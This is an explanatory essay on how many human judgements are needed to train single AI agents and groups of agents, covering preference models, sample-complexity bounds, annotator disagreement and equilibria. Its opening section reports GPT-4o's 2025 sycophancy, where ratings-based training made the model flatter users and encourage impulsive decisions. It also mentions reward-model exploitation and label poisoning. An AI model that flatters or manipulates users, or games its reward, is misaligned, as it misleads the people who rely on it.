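Users supply judgements at no charge when they click a thumbs up or ask for a different answer. OpenAI said in April 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If 1% of them rated one reply a week, they would supply 5 million judgements, which would cost $25 million to buy at $5 each. Users also know what they wanted, which a hired annotator has to guess.

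Such judgements can mislead badly, as OpenAI learned in April 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, and it said ChatGPT's memory of past conversations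 may have worsened sycophancy in some cases.

The checks before release had the same weakness. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

More clicks would not have helped, because the error was in what users rewarded. A few paid testers noticed something that did not show up in users' reactions. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, similarly complains that people who vote on the public site Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) reward neat formatting and emojis without checking the facts. Chen sells the paid alternative, so he is not neutral, but his complaint fits what happened at OpenAI.

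User reactions still show which answers people abandon or complain about. They are least useful where a pleasant answer and a good answer differ. Users also often see only the end of an agent's work, so a thumbs up for a finished purchase doesn't show whether the agent misled the seller.

### Money, qualified people or agreement

Money doesn't seem to be the main limit for the leading developers. Their orders made Mercor and Handshake grow quickly, and Contrary Research says that Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion in one year on simulated environments for training agents. Money limits smaller developers more, since even NVIDIA turned to synthetic data partly because of the expense.

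There is also no general shortage of people. Katya was ready to work, but her project vanished. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who do this work in the evenings, and new graduates with advanced degrees who can't find work. Many would presumably leave if the job market improved, so today's supply of experts depends partly on weak demand for their usual skills.

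Shortages appear in particular fields. A developer that offers a civil rights attorney $400 an hour is competing with clients for the attorney's time. Demand is moving towards such specialists. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. Higher pay can draw more members of a profession into the work, but it can't quickly increase the number of people trained in that profession.

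Disagreement limits supply in a way that more hiring doesn't always fix. The annotators for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers in Bai and colleagues' project only about 63% of the time. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and each annotator independently finds it with probability *p*. Two annotators then agree with probability

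$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p \approx 0.84$$

A majority vote of three such annotators would be right about 93% of the time, and a vote of five about 97%. Going from one annotator to three therefore triples the price for a gain of about nine percentage points, and going from three to five raises the price by another two-thirds for about four more.

This only works if the annotators make independent mistakes. When Surge re-examined a Google dataset of Reddit posts that workers in India had labelled by emotion, it judged 30% of the labels to be severely wrong. One sarcastic post about cold McDonald's food was labelled "love". Surge was promoting its own annotators, but the example shows how people who lack the same background knowledge can all make the same mistake, so a third vote from the same group would probably have confirmed the wrong label.

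Annotators who judge on behalf of different principals, like the two companies with the test machine, can disagree without either side being mistaken. A majority vote would then only show which side had more annotators, so the developer has to pay for judgements from both sides.

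## How many judgements does it take to train one agent?

In the inequality, *J* is the number of judgements in one round of training. For a single agent, statistical theory implies that the number of comparisons needed grows like *d*/ε², where *d* is the number of features of an answer that people's preferences depend on, and ε is how far the trained agent may fall short of the best possible one. Long runs and disagreement between annotators can raise that number enormously. Pretraining lowers it, and choosing questions well can too.

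### The Bradley-Terry model

The theory starts from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that RLHF reward models commonly use. Each answer has a reward *r*, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

In the formula, how often people choose A depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, people choose A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95%. The formula assumes that people sometimes pick the worse answer, and how often they do shows how large the gap is.

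*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of *d* features. For the two replies to the panicking user, the features might measure warmth and length. A program can compute the features of any reply, but it has to estimate the weights from people's choices.

### Where d/ε² comes from

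Suppose replies differ only in warmth, so there is one weight to learn. Each comparison is then like a toss of a biased coin, and the bias depends on the weight. After *n* comparisons, the typical error in the estimated bias is proportional to 1/√*n*, and so is the error in the weight, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

Every further weight adds about 1/*n* to the squared error of the predicted reward, so *d* weights bring it to about *d*/*n*. Setting the error √(*d*/*n*) equal to ε and solving for *n* gives *d*/ε². The full result of Zhu and colleagues, without one small technical term, rearranges to

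$$n \approx C \cdot \frac{\Lambda^2}{\gamma^2} \cdot \frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ε is the gap in average reward between the trained policy and the best one, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and *C* is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The range of the rewards determines γ, and Λ measures coverage. The paper also proves that in the worst case no method can beat Λ²*d*/ε² by more than a constant factor, so better analysis of the same data can't remove the dependence on *d* or ε.

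The table sets everything except *d* and ε to 1, omits the logarithm, and uses the previous section's price of $5 per comparison.

| Features *d* | Comparisons for ε = 0.1 | Cost | Comparisons for ε = 0.05 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | $50,000 | 40,000 | $200,000 |
| 4,000 | 400,000 | $2 million | 1.6 million | $8 million |

The ratios in this table are more trustworthy than the counts, because the true constants could be far from 1.

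The range of rewards is one reason. If rewards lie between −*R* and *R*, then γ = 1/(2 + e^*R* + e^−*R*). The factor 1/γ² is about 26 when *R* is 1 and about 3,200 when *R* is 4. When one answer is far better than the other, nearly everyone picks it, so the label contains almost no information about how much better it is. The lower bound doesn't contain γ, though, so the actual effect of a wide range may be smaller than this formula suggests.

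Coverage can matter even more. If no pair in the data differed in warmth, Λ would be infinite, because no number of such comparisons could reveal the weight on warmth. The usual method is to fit a reward model and then choose the top-scoring answer. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which this method loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons it has. An answer that hardly appears in the data can get a high score by luck, and the policy then picks it. Deducting a margin from the scores of answers with little data behind them makes the loss shrink like 1/√*n*. The penalty in RLHF that keeps a model close to its starting point has a similar effect.

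### Why pretrained models need fewer labels

By the formula, a model with 9 billion parameters (*d* = 9 billion) would seem to need 900 billion comparisons at ε = 0.1, over 600,000 times as many as Meta collected for Llama 2.

The relevant *d* is much smaller because pretraining supplies the features. Developers remove the last layer of a pretrained language model and use the rest to turn each answer into a list of numbers, often a few thousand long. In the simplest version, human comparisons need only set one weight per number. The model has already learned from ordinary text how a warm reply differs from a blunt one, so annotators only need to show which kind people want. Zhu and colleagues add that sensible prompts and answers usually occupy a small part of the space of possible features, which lowers the effective *d* further.

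This picture is simplified. InstructGPT's developers adjusted the whole network, including the part that produces the features, so nobody can work out *d* from the model's design. Pretraining also helps only with distinctions the model has learned to make. If its features don't separate reversible actions from irreversible ones, better weights on those features won't separate them.

Rankings can provide more information for the same human effort. OpenAI split the rankings used to train InstructGPT into pairs, which works. But in simulations with rankings of four and nine items, Zhu and colleagues got smaller errors by fitting each ranking as a whole, and the advantage was larger with nine.

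### Long runs

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. The longest runs in the 500-hour annotation project are coding runs of 180 turns each. Comparing two of them gives at most one bit about 360 turns, and the label doesn't show which turns made the difference.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) calculates how many runs an agent needs when it learns from a fixed set of runs and each run has a single noisy score. For runs of *H* steps with good coverage, the agent needs about *H*⁴/ε² runs, and no method can do substantially better in the worst case. This limit holds even if the agent has only two actions and their effects are perfectly predictable, so the difficulty comes from reducing a whole run to one score. Comparisons between two runs give the same dependence on *H*,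 up to constants that depend on how people choose.

The number of runs grows with the fourth power of *H* if ε, the allowed error in a run's total reward, stays fixed. Going from 10 steps to 100 then multiplies the number of runs by 10,000. But the total reward also grows with *H*, so a fixed ε is a stricter requirement for longer runs. If the allowed average error per step stays fixed instead, the number of runs grows by a factor of 100.

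Tasks in which every step has to be right are much harder. Ren and Xie show that if the only label is whether the whole run succeeded, learning a task with *H* steps can take on the order of 2^*H* runs, because random choices almost always fail and a failure doesn't show which step was wrong. That is about a million runs for twenty steps and a billion for thirty. Learning is much easier for a pretrained agent that already gets most steps right, because enough of its runs succeed for the labels to be informative.

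The number of features can also grow with the length of a run. Zhu and colleagues' bound for whole runs uses the same weights at every step, so *d* stays the same. But what counts as good often changes during a task. For example, reading dozens of files is sensible at the start of a coding job but wasteful at the end. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a reward defined over whole runs is comparable to a separate reward function for each step. With 100 features and 180 steps, separate functions would have 18,000 weights in total, which would raise the 10,000 comparisons in the first row of the table to 1.8 million.

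Coverage also gets harder, because a dataset may contain every step of a good run without containing any run like it. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that covering whole runs can be exponentially harder than covering single steps, and that learning from comparisons of runs can't in general avoid this. Ren and Xie need to cover only single steps, but they assume, among other things, that all the runs come from one policy. The risk of exponential difficulty therefore depends on how developers collect the data.

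The obvious remedy is to have people judge shorter pieces, as they did in 2017 with clips of one or two seconds. Labelling each step of a solution also works, although the benefit may not carry over to other kinds of task. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on automatically labelled steps of mathematical solutions. These models identified correct answers to mathematics problems better than models trained only on final results, but they had no consistent advantage on science questions and programming, where the training data had no step labels.

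### The price of disagreement

The Bradley-Terry formula allows for close calls, but annotators also make plain mistakes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *ROPO* (2024) shows that if a random share η of the labels is wrong, the distance between the preference DPO learns and 50/50 is multiplied by 1 − 2η. When η is 0.16, a true preference of 80% is learned as about 70%. DPO still ranks the better answer higher as long as η is below one half, so purely random mistakes mostly slow learning.

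How much slower follows from the same reasoning as before. Detecting a signal half as strong takes four times as many labels, so random mistakes multiply the number of labels by about 1/(1 − 2η)². Under the previous section's assumption that annotators err independently and equally often, this depends only on *a*, the share of pairs on which two annotators agree:

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\eta)^2} = \frac{1}{2a-1}$$

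InstructGPT's annotators agreed 73% of the time, which gives a multiplier of 2.2. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers gives 3.8. Both multipliers are probably too high, because part of the disagreement comes from close calls that the Bradley-Terry formula already accounts for.

The calculation also suggests that having three people judge every pair is an inefficient way to collect training data. At InstructGPT's rate of agreement, a majority vote of three lowers the multiplier from 2.2 to about 1.3, but each vote uses three judgements, so it takes about four judgements to match one perfect label. Giving each annotator a new pair takes only 2.2. Developers still need repeat votes on some pairs to measure how often annotators disagree. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), for example, corrects for flipped labels but assumes a known flip rate, which developers would have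 to tune in practice.

More labels don't help with every kind of mistake. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater's competence with two numbers. One measures how deliberately the rater chooses, from pure guessing to perfect consistency. The other measures how close the rater's idea of a good run is to the true one. Extra comparisons average out the guessing, but if the rater's idea is wrong, they only give a more precise estimate of that wrong idea.

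### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Comparing a random pair of answers often adds little information, because the two are nearly the same or because earlier comparisons already show which one annotators would prefer. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing pairs whose features differ in the direction that past comparisons cover least. For agents, *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulates new runs that resemble those of the best policy and has annotators compare them, so they don't spend time on runs that are clearly bad or that the simulator can't predict.

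Eight answers to the same question form 28 pairs. Someone who draws pairs at random, with repeats, needs about 110 draws on average to see them all, while a standard sorting method can rank the answers with at most 17 comparisons, provided people judge consistently.

Ignoring this difference can make other kinds of feedback look better than they are. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate that with eight candidate solutions per problem, training on graded scores takes about 1/24 as many samples as training on comparisons. Their formula implies roughly 192 comparisons per problem, which makes sense only if the pairs are random and often repeat. The advantage disappears when the *d*/ε² term dominates. The scores in their experiments came from an AI judge.

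A learner that chooses its own questions can also choose uninformative ones. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with one good answer and two equally bad ones. An existing method, VPO, keeps trying the bad answers because its estimate of how they compare with the good one is uncertain. But it compares them with each other, which never resolves the uncertainty. With a probability of at least 16%, this continues for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the ratio of the reward range to the strength of the penalty for changing the model. If that ratio is 20, the method can waste more than 240 million comparisons. To fix this, Li and Yan compare an answer from the newest policy with one from the policy before it.

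In practice the gain may be small. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, using AI judges in place of people. Active selection had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle of questions and updates took about 20 times as long. The paper suggests that the models were already so capable after pretraining that almost any pair of their own answers was useful. Selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, which lost roughly 10 points on standard benchmarks in some random-pair experiments but almost nothing with selected pairs.

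The selection rule may be partly to blame. It first chose the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then picked the pairs of answers with the largest estimated gap in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model can already predict the outcomes of those pairs best, so judging them provides the least information.

### Google DeepMind's tenfold saving

A Google DeepMind experiment reports a much larger gain. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 varied prompts, with one choice between two replies for each prompt. They compared four algorithms:

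1. Offline RLHF collects all the choices on replies from the starting model. It then trains a reward model, and finally the language model.
2. Periodic RLHF retrains after every 25,600 choices and collects the next ones on replies from the improved model.
3. Online RLHF updates both models after every 64 choices. It writes 16 replies to each prompt and asks about two of them at random.
4. Information-directed exploration updates just as often but selects the two replies. Its reward model has 100 small extra networks that make different predictions where the data are thin, and the algorithm asks about the pair on which those predictions vary most.

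One prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The most informative pair of replies was "positive" and "Neutral.", which gives an annotator a real choice. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which are the same answer in different words.

Information-directed exploration matched offline RLHF with fewer than 20,000 comparisons instead of 200,000, judged by how often each trained model's reply beat the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. At $5 per comparison, the saving would be about $900,000.

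A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, made all of these choices in place of human annotators. It is much larger than the Gemma model, so its preferences are fairly complex, but it follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, without the fatigue or shifting standards of human annotators. The same reward model judged the final test, so a Gemma model that learned to exploit the reward model's quirks would have looked better than it was. An experiment with real annotators could well find a smaller gain.

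Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's results and extended it to project that a million choices with their algorithm would match a billion with offline RLHF, a thousandfold gain. This projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest amount of data they tested. The gain could plausibly grow with more data, because offline replies all come from the starting model and cover an improving model's replies less and less well, but the experiment doesn't show that it would keep growing that far.

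The tenfold gain is also consistent with the results of Oh and colleagues. Their random baseline already collected pairs from the current model during training, so they measured only the benefit of selecting pairs. Google DeepMind's comparison with offline RLHF also includes the benefits of frequent updates and of a small change to the training signal that stopped online training from collapsing. Collecting comparisons as the model improves is probably the safer first step for a developer that still collects them all in advance.

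### More data with little gain

Hou and colleagues were much more pessimistic about data in 2024. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model with RLHF on more than 200,000 prompts. Its scores on mathematics and programming tests rose quickly at first and then barely moved, even though its reward-model scores kept rising. Larger models also gained less. With the same reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter model to 1.9% for one with 200 billion.

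In that experiment, Hou and colleagues increased the number of practice prompts while holding the reward model fixed. Practice prompts need no new human judgements, so the plateau is weak evidence about the value of more labels, although Asghari and colleagues cite the work as evidence that current RLHF gains little even from much more preference data. The plateau is consistent with Hou and colleagues' suspicion that errors in the reward model were holding training back. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise found that raising the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% made the model worse, and attributed this to a shortage of good prompts.

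Hou and colleagues improved the reward model itself by giving it more data. They used up to 11,000 mathematics questions, each with between 5 and 40 solutions labelled as correct or incorrect. Performance rose almost in a straight line as they added questions, and for the same total number of solutions, more questions worked better than more solutions per question. If the same holds for human preferences, a developer with a fixed budget for judgements should spend it on new prompts before buying more comparisons on old ones.

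## How does the number of judgements grow with the number of agents?

How fast the number of judgements grows depends mostly on how the agents affect each other. Five agents with ten options each can act together in 100,000 ways, and each further agent multiplies that number by ten. A developer who already knows a stable arrangement can check it by comparing a few dozen outcomes. Finding one is harder, and if any agent can affect any other in any way, the number of judgements needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of agents.

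### Two games that look the same

Zhang and colleagues use two small games in which one agent picks the row and wants a high number, and the other picks the column and wants a low one. They use these games to prove that data on the equilibrium alone are not enough, so their unilateral coverage condition also requires data on every departure by a single agent.

| | Game 1, left | Game 1, right | Game 2, left | Game 2, right |
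|---|---|---|---|---|
| top | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| bottom | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The equilibrium of Game 1 is top-left. If the row agent moves to the bottom, it gets 0 instead of 0.5. If the column agent moves right, the number rises to 1, which is worse for the column agent. By the same reasoning, the equilibrium of Game 2 is bottom-right.

Now suppose the dataset contains only top-left and bottom-right runs. It covers each game's equilibrium, but both outcomes are worth 0.5 in both games, so annotators split evenly between them in either game. For any pair of policies, the amounts the two agents could gain by changing only their own policy add up to 1 across the two games. So the learner's error is at least 0.5 in at least one game, however many labels it has.

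Runs that end top-right distinguish the two games, because they are worth 1 in Game 1 and 0 in Game 2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an annotator judging for the row agent prefers top-right to top-left 62% of the time in Game 1 and 38% of the time in Game 2. The majority vote among about 43 such labels identifies the right game with 95% confidence.

The method behind the positive half of the theorem similarly makes two estimates for every possible joint policy: a cautious one of what each agent gets, and a generous one of what that agent could get by departing from it. It then picks the joint policy with the smallest total difference between the two estimates. If the data leave out the departures, the generous estimates stay high and no policy looks stable. Going through every joint policy takes far too much computing, so Zhang and colleagues used a simpler method in their experiments.

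### Particle worlds and a kitchen

They trained agents on four simulated tasks. In Spread, agents cover landmarks without colliding. In Reference, two agents each know only the other's target, so they have to communicate. In Tag, three chasers pursue a runner whose behaviour is fixed. In Overcooked, two cooks fetch ingredients, cook them and serve the dish. They varied the mix of runs but kept the amount of data for each task the same. The table gives the scores for two of the tasks. Higher scores are better.

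| Training runs | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| all expert | −29.0 | 3 |
| ¾ expert, ¼ random | −18.8 | 35 |
| ½ expert, ¼ with one weaker agent among experts, ¼ random | −18.8 | 222 |
| ¼ each of these three kinds and of runs with only weaker agents | −18.9 | 239 |

The Overcooked results support the theory well. Replacing a third of the expert runs with runs in which one agent was weaker raised the score from 35 to 222 with one learning algorithm and from 50 to 215 with another. A third algorithm scored zero on both mixes. Scores varied a lot between repetitions, but not enough to explain these gains.

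The other tasks support it less. In Reference, the agents needed some bad runs for contrast, but random runs were enough. In Spread, all four mixes scored about −21. In Tag, the share of expert runs mattered more than variety.

All four tasks also have a shared goal, and training added the agents' rewards together. The experiments therefore don't test agents with conflicting interests, which is where the theorem matters most. The preferences came from a program, which labelled 384,000 pairs drawn from 38,400 runs for each particle task. At the earlier price of $5 per comparison, with only one label per pair, human labels would have cost $1.9 million for each particle task and $48,000 for Overcooked's 9,600 pairs.

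Zhang and colleagues also added agents to Spread without changing the settings. With four agents, the best mix scored −31.1 per agent, against −50.8 for agents that moved at random. The advantage shrank with each agent they added, and with seven, the trained agents did worse than the random ones, at −25.5 against −23.6. Because the settings stayed the same, the experiment doesn't show whether more labels would have helped, but it suggests that settings tuned for a few agents can fail with seven.

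### Counting single departures

Suppose *m* agents each choose once among ten options, and in equilibrium each agent always makes the same choice. Each agent can depart from the equilibrium in nine ways, so the equilibrium and all the single-agent departures make up 9*m* + 1 of the 10^*m* possible joint choices. Comparing each departure with the equilibrium takes 9*m* pairs. If every agent serves a different interest, each pair needs *m* labels.

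| Agents | Joint choices | Equilibrium and single departures | Labels, one per agent for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 19 | 36 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 46 | 225 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 91 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 10^1000 | 9,001 | 9 million |

Checking only whether the arrangement is stable doesn't require most of the labels in the last column. An agent departs if it gains by departing, so only its own label matters for that pair, and five agents need 45 labels instead of 225. The other labels show which agents the departure would harm.

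These figures assume that annotators never err, so they count each label once. If every departure leaves the departing agent 0.5 worse off, as in the two small games, getting all 45 verdicts right with 95% confidence takes about 150 labels per pair. That is 6,750 labels, or about $34,000 at $5 each. Collecting all five agents' labels would raise the total to about $169,000, and a company could easily pay either amount.

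However, developers have to know the equilibrium before they can tell which 46 of the 100,000 joint choices to label. To find it, they could start with any joint choice, look for an agent that would gain by changing its choice, let it switch, and repeat. This works if all the agents share a goal, because each switch improves the team's result. If their interests conflict, the process can go on forever. For example, if one agent wants the same time slot as another, and the other wants a different slot, one of them always has a reason to switch.

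In such games the agents have to randomise, so coverage requires more judgements. If each of five agents switches between two of its ten options, the equilibrium consists of 2⁵ = 32 joint choices. Single departures add another 640, for a total of 672, compared with 46 when no agent randomises. This total more than doubles with each further agent. Longer runs also increase it, because an early departure leads to situations that the equilibrium never reaches.

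### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Theorists have studied searches for an equilibrium in which each question names a joint choice and the answer gives every agent's exact payoff. Such answers are more informative than any human judgement. Babichenko (2013), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium can take a number of questions exponential in the number of agents, including with methods that use randomness. He used a strict definition, in which every option an agent ever plays must be nearly its best one. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, extended the result to the usual definition, in which only the agent's average payoff must be close to the best possible. *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2021) notes that Rubinstein's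 bound holds even if a fixed share of the agents are allowed to be far from their best choice.

These bounds count questions and don't depend on unproved assumptions about computing. They also apply to human comparisons, because an annotator's comparison of two payoffs can be simulated from their exact values. A method that needed few comparisons could therefore be turned into one that needed few payoff questions, which the theorems rule out.

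*Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that even if each principal understood its own interests perfectly and let the agents talk, the amount of information the agents must exchange to find an approximate Nash equilibrium would also grow exponentially with the number of agents in the worst case.

The exponents are tiny, though. Babichenko's bound for *n* agents with two options each is about 2^(*n*/22,170), which is hardly more than one question for a thousand agents. With 3,609 options each, it is still below one question at 100 agents but reaches about 2 million at 300. It also applies to an accuracy of one part in 20 million, much finer than human feedback could achieve. The theorems rule out a method that works for every large group with few judgements, but they don't show that a particular team of ten needs billions.

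### Correlated equilibria

The number of judgements needed falls sharply if the agents can take advice from a shared source. Suppose a scheduler picks a joint choice at random and privately tells each agent its part. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by disobeying while the others obey. In a *coarse* correlated equilibrium, each agent must decide whether to obey before it hears the advice, so it has fewer ways to disobey. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, but the reverse is not true.

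Hart and Nisan (2013), in *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, describe how to find an approximate one. In every round, each agent learns what each of its options would have earned, given what the others did. It then plays the options it regrets not choosing more often. After enough rounds, the record of joint choices is an approximate correlated equilibrium with a probability of at least one half, and if it isn't, the agents start again. With *m* agents, *k* options each and payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected number of payoffs to look up is at most

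$$\frac{32\,mk\,\ln(2mk)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For ten agents with ten options each and ε = 0.1, the method needs about 1.7 million payoffs, out of 100 billion in the full table. For five agents it needs about 740,000, more than the 500,000 in the full table, so it reduces the number of payoffs only when there are at least six agents. Hart and Nisan also show that this saving requires both randomness and approximation, and that the worst case is exponential if either is missing.

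Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, extended this to games with many steps. Earlier methods estimated a value for every joint choice in every situation, which for ten agents with ten options means ten billion numbers per situation. In V-learning, each agent estimates one number per situation, namely how well it can expect to do from there, and it uses only its own actions and rewards. A coarse correlated equilibrium then takes about

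$$\frac{H^5\,S\,A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

runs, where *H* is the number of steps, *S* the number of situations and *A* the largest number of options any agent has. With ten options each, *A* is 10 whether there are two agents or two hundred. Song, Mei and Bai (2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, found the same rate independently, with only a logarithm of the number of agents in the remaining terms.

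The savings in human feedback are smaller than these formulas suggest. Every run produces rewards for every agent, so if people supply the rewards, the number of judgements still grows in proportion to *m*. Because of the factor *H*⁵, doubling the length of a run multiplies the number of runs by 32. Agents also have to try bad options to learn, which a developer can allow in a simulation but hardly in real negotiations with another company.

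### When people say only which is better

Feedback that consists of comparisons poses a further problem for correlated equilibria, because it shows which choice was better but not by how much. Suppose an agent can either follow the scheduler or always book a slot, and following is better on half the days and worse on the other half. Whether the agent should follow depends on how much it gains by following on the good days and loses on the bad ones.

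Many different payoffs can produce the same preferences. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (Barakat, 2026) proves that the only coarse correlated equilibria that remain equilibria under all of those payoffs are mixtures of pure Nash equilibria, meaning Nash equilibria in which no agent randomises. Preferences are enough to identify the pure Nash equilibria themselves, because checking one requires only knowing which option each agent prefers while the others' choices stay fixed. So although coarse correlated equilibria take fewer questions to find than Nash equilibria, each answer generally has to give more information than which option an agent prefers.

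Ratings provide some of the missing information. Repeated comparisons can provide it too if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula, because the share who prefer an option then shows how much better it is. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, study a version of the formula for rankings. In one setting, people rank all of an agent's options every round by how well each would have done on average so far. If these rankings are noisy enough, agents that learn from them reach an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, but if people rank almost perfectly consistently, no method can guarantee this kind of learning. In the other setting, people consider only the current round, and no method can guarantee this learning in general, though it is possible when payoffs change slowly.

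For a single agent, disagreement between annotators raised the number of labels needed. With several agents, a little inconsistency is useful because it indicates how much better one option is than another. A developer who needs that information should probably ask for it directly, for instance with a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", instead of relying on annotators to be inconsistent by the right amount.

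Barakat also has a positive result for agents whose preferences all follow one common ranking of outcomes, as in a team. With one comparison per agent in each round, their choices eventually converge to the set of Nash equilibria, as long as each comparison is right more than half the time. The result doesn't give the number of comparisons needed.

### Corrupted labels

Somebody may also tamper with the data. A seller, for example, could submit false judgements so that buyers' agents learn to accept bad deals. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* assumes that an attacker can change a share η of the runs and labels at will. Accuracy is measured by the total gap, meaning the sum of what each agent could still gain by departing alone. Without constants and small terms, the guarantees for *m* agents and *n* labelled pairs are

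$$m\,\eta + \frac{m}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\text{(all behaviour covered)}, \qquad m\sqrt{\eta} + \frac{m}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\text{(single departures covered)}$$

If an attacker controls 1% of the data, the first term is 0.01*m* with full coverage and 0.1*m* with single departures only. These bounds therefore suggest that the dataset with only single departures is much easier to poison. It is not yet known whether a better method could avoid the square root.

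The second term shrinks with more labels, but *n* has to rise 25-fold to hold the total gap steady when a group grows from two agents to ten. More labels don't reduce the first term, so the tolerable share of corrupted data would fall from, say, 5% to 0.2%. Both requirements disappear if the developer cares about the average gap per agent instead of the total. The total may be the safer measure for agents with different owners, since an average can hide one agent with a strong reason to cheat.

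The paper also relaxes its target to coarse correlated equilibria, which makes the computation feasible but leaves the terms for labels and corruption unchanged. The large savings of V-learning come from letting agents gather new runs as they learn, which isn't possible with a fixed dataset.

### Growth by structure

Real groups usually have some structure, and most kinds of structure reduce the cost.

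If agents are identical and each one's payoff depends only on how many others choose each option, ten agents with two options each have 20 cases to learn instead of 1,024. With ten options each, there are 486,200 cases instead of ten billion. If no single agent has much influence on the others either, the number of questions can be far smaller. *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* cites a method for two options in which the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents, at a rather coarse accuracy of 1/8. In a related cooperative setting, *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) has agents learn from a sample of *k* others, with an error of about 1/√*k*, or about 0.1 for a sample of 100.

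When agents share one goal, Song and colleagues can improve them one at a time. The number of runs then grows with the sum of the agents' options (100 for ten agents with ten options each) rather than their product. Because the goal is shared, each pair of runs also needs only one label, however many agents there are.

When interaction is local, each agent affects only a few others. For example, a lead agent's helpers might each deal only with the lead and one colleague. If each agent has ten options and its payoff depends on its own choice and those of two others, it has 1,000 cases to learn, and ten agents have 10,000 in total. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) describes a more general result by Goldberg and Roth: for any game with a short description, the number of questions needed to find an approximate equilibrium grows only polynomially. Their method needs few questions,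 but Babichenko notes that it takes an impractical amount of computing.

| How the agents affect each other | Target | Growth with *m* agents | Labels per pair of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| identical agents | approximate Nash | polynomial, or log *m* if each has little influence | 1 if they share an owner |
| one shared goal | approximate Nash | total number of options, 10*m* with ten each | 1 |
| local interaction | approximate Nash | polynomial | up to *m* |
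| unrestricted | approximate Nash | exponential in the worst case | up to *m* |
| unrestricted | approximate correlated | about *m* log *m* payoffs | already counted in the growth |

The rows use different measures of accuracy, so the table is a guide to how the number of judgements grows and can't be used to compare the numbers needed for two particular groups. A group can also move from one row to another, for example when agents that had interacted only locally all start to edit the same files.

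### Is an equilibrium worth finding?

A designer usually wants a good result, but an equilibrium can be a bad one, as when both agents grab every slot on the test machine. Better data would only help a learner find that bad equilibrium more reliably. Games can also have several equilibria of very different value, as Song and colleagues note, so a method that finds one may not find the best.

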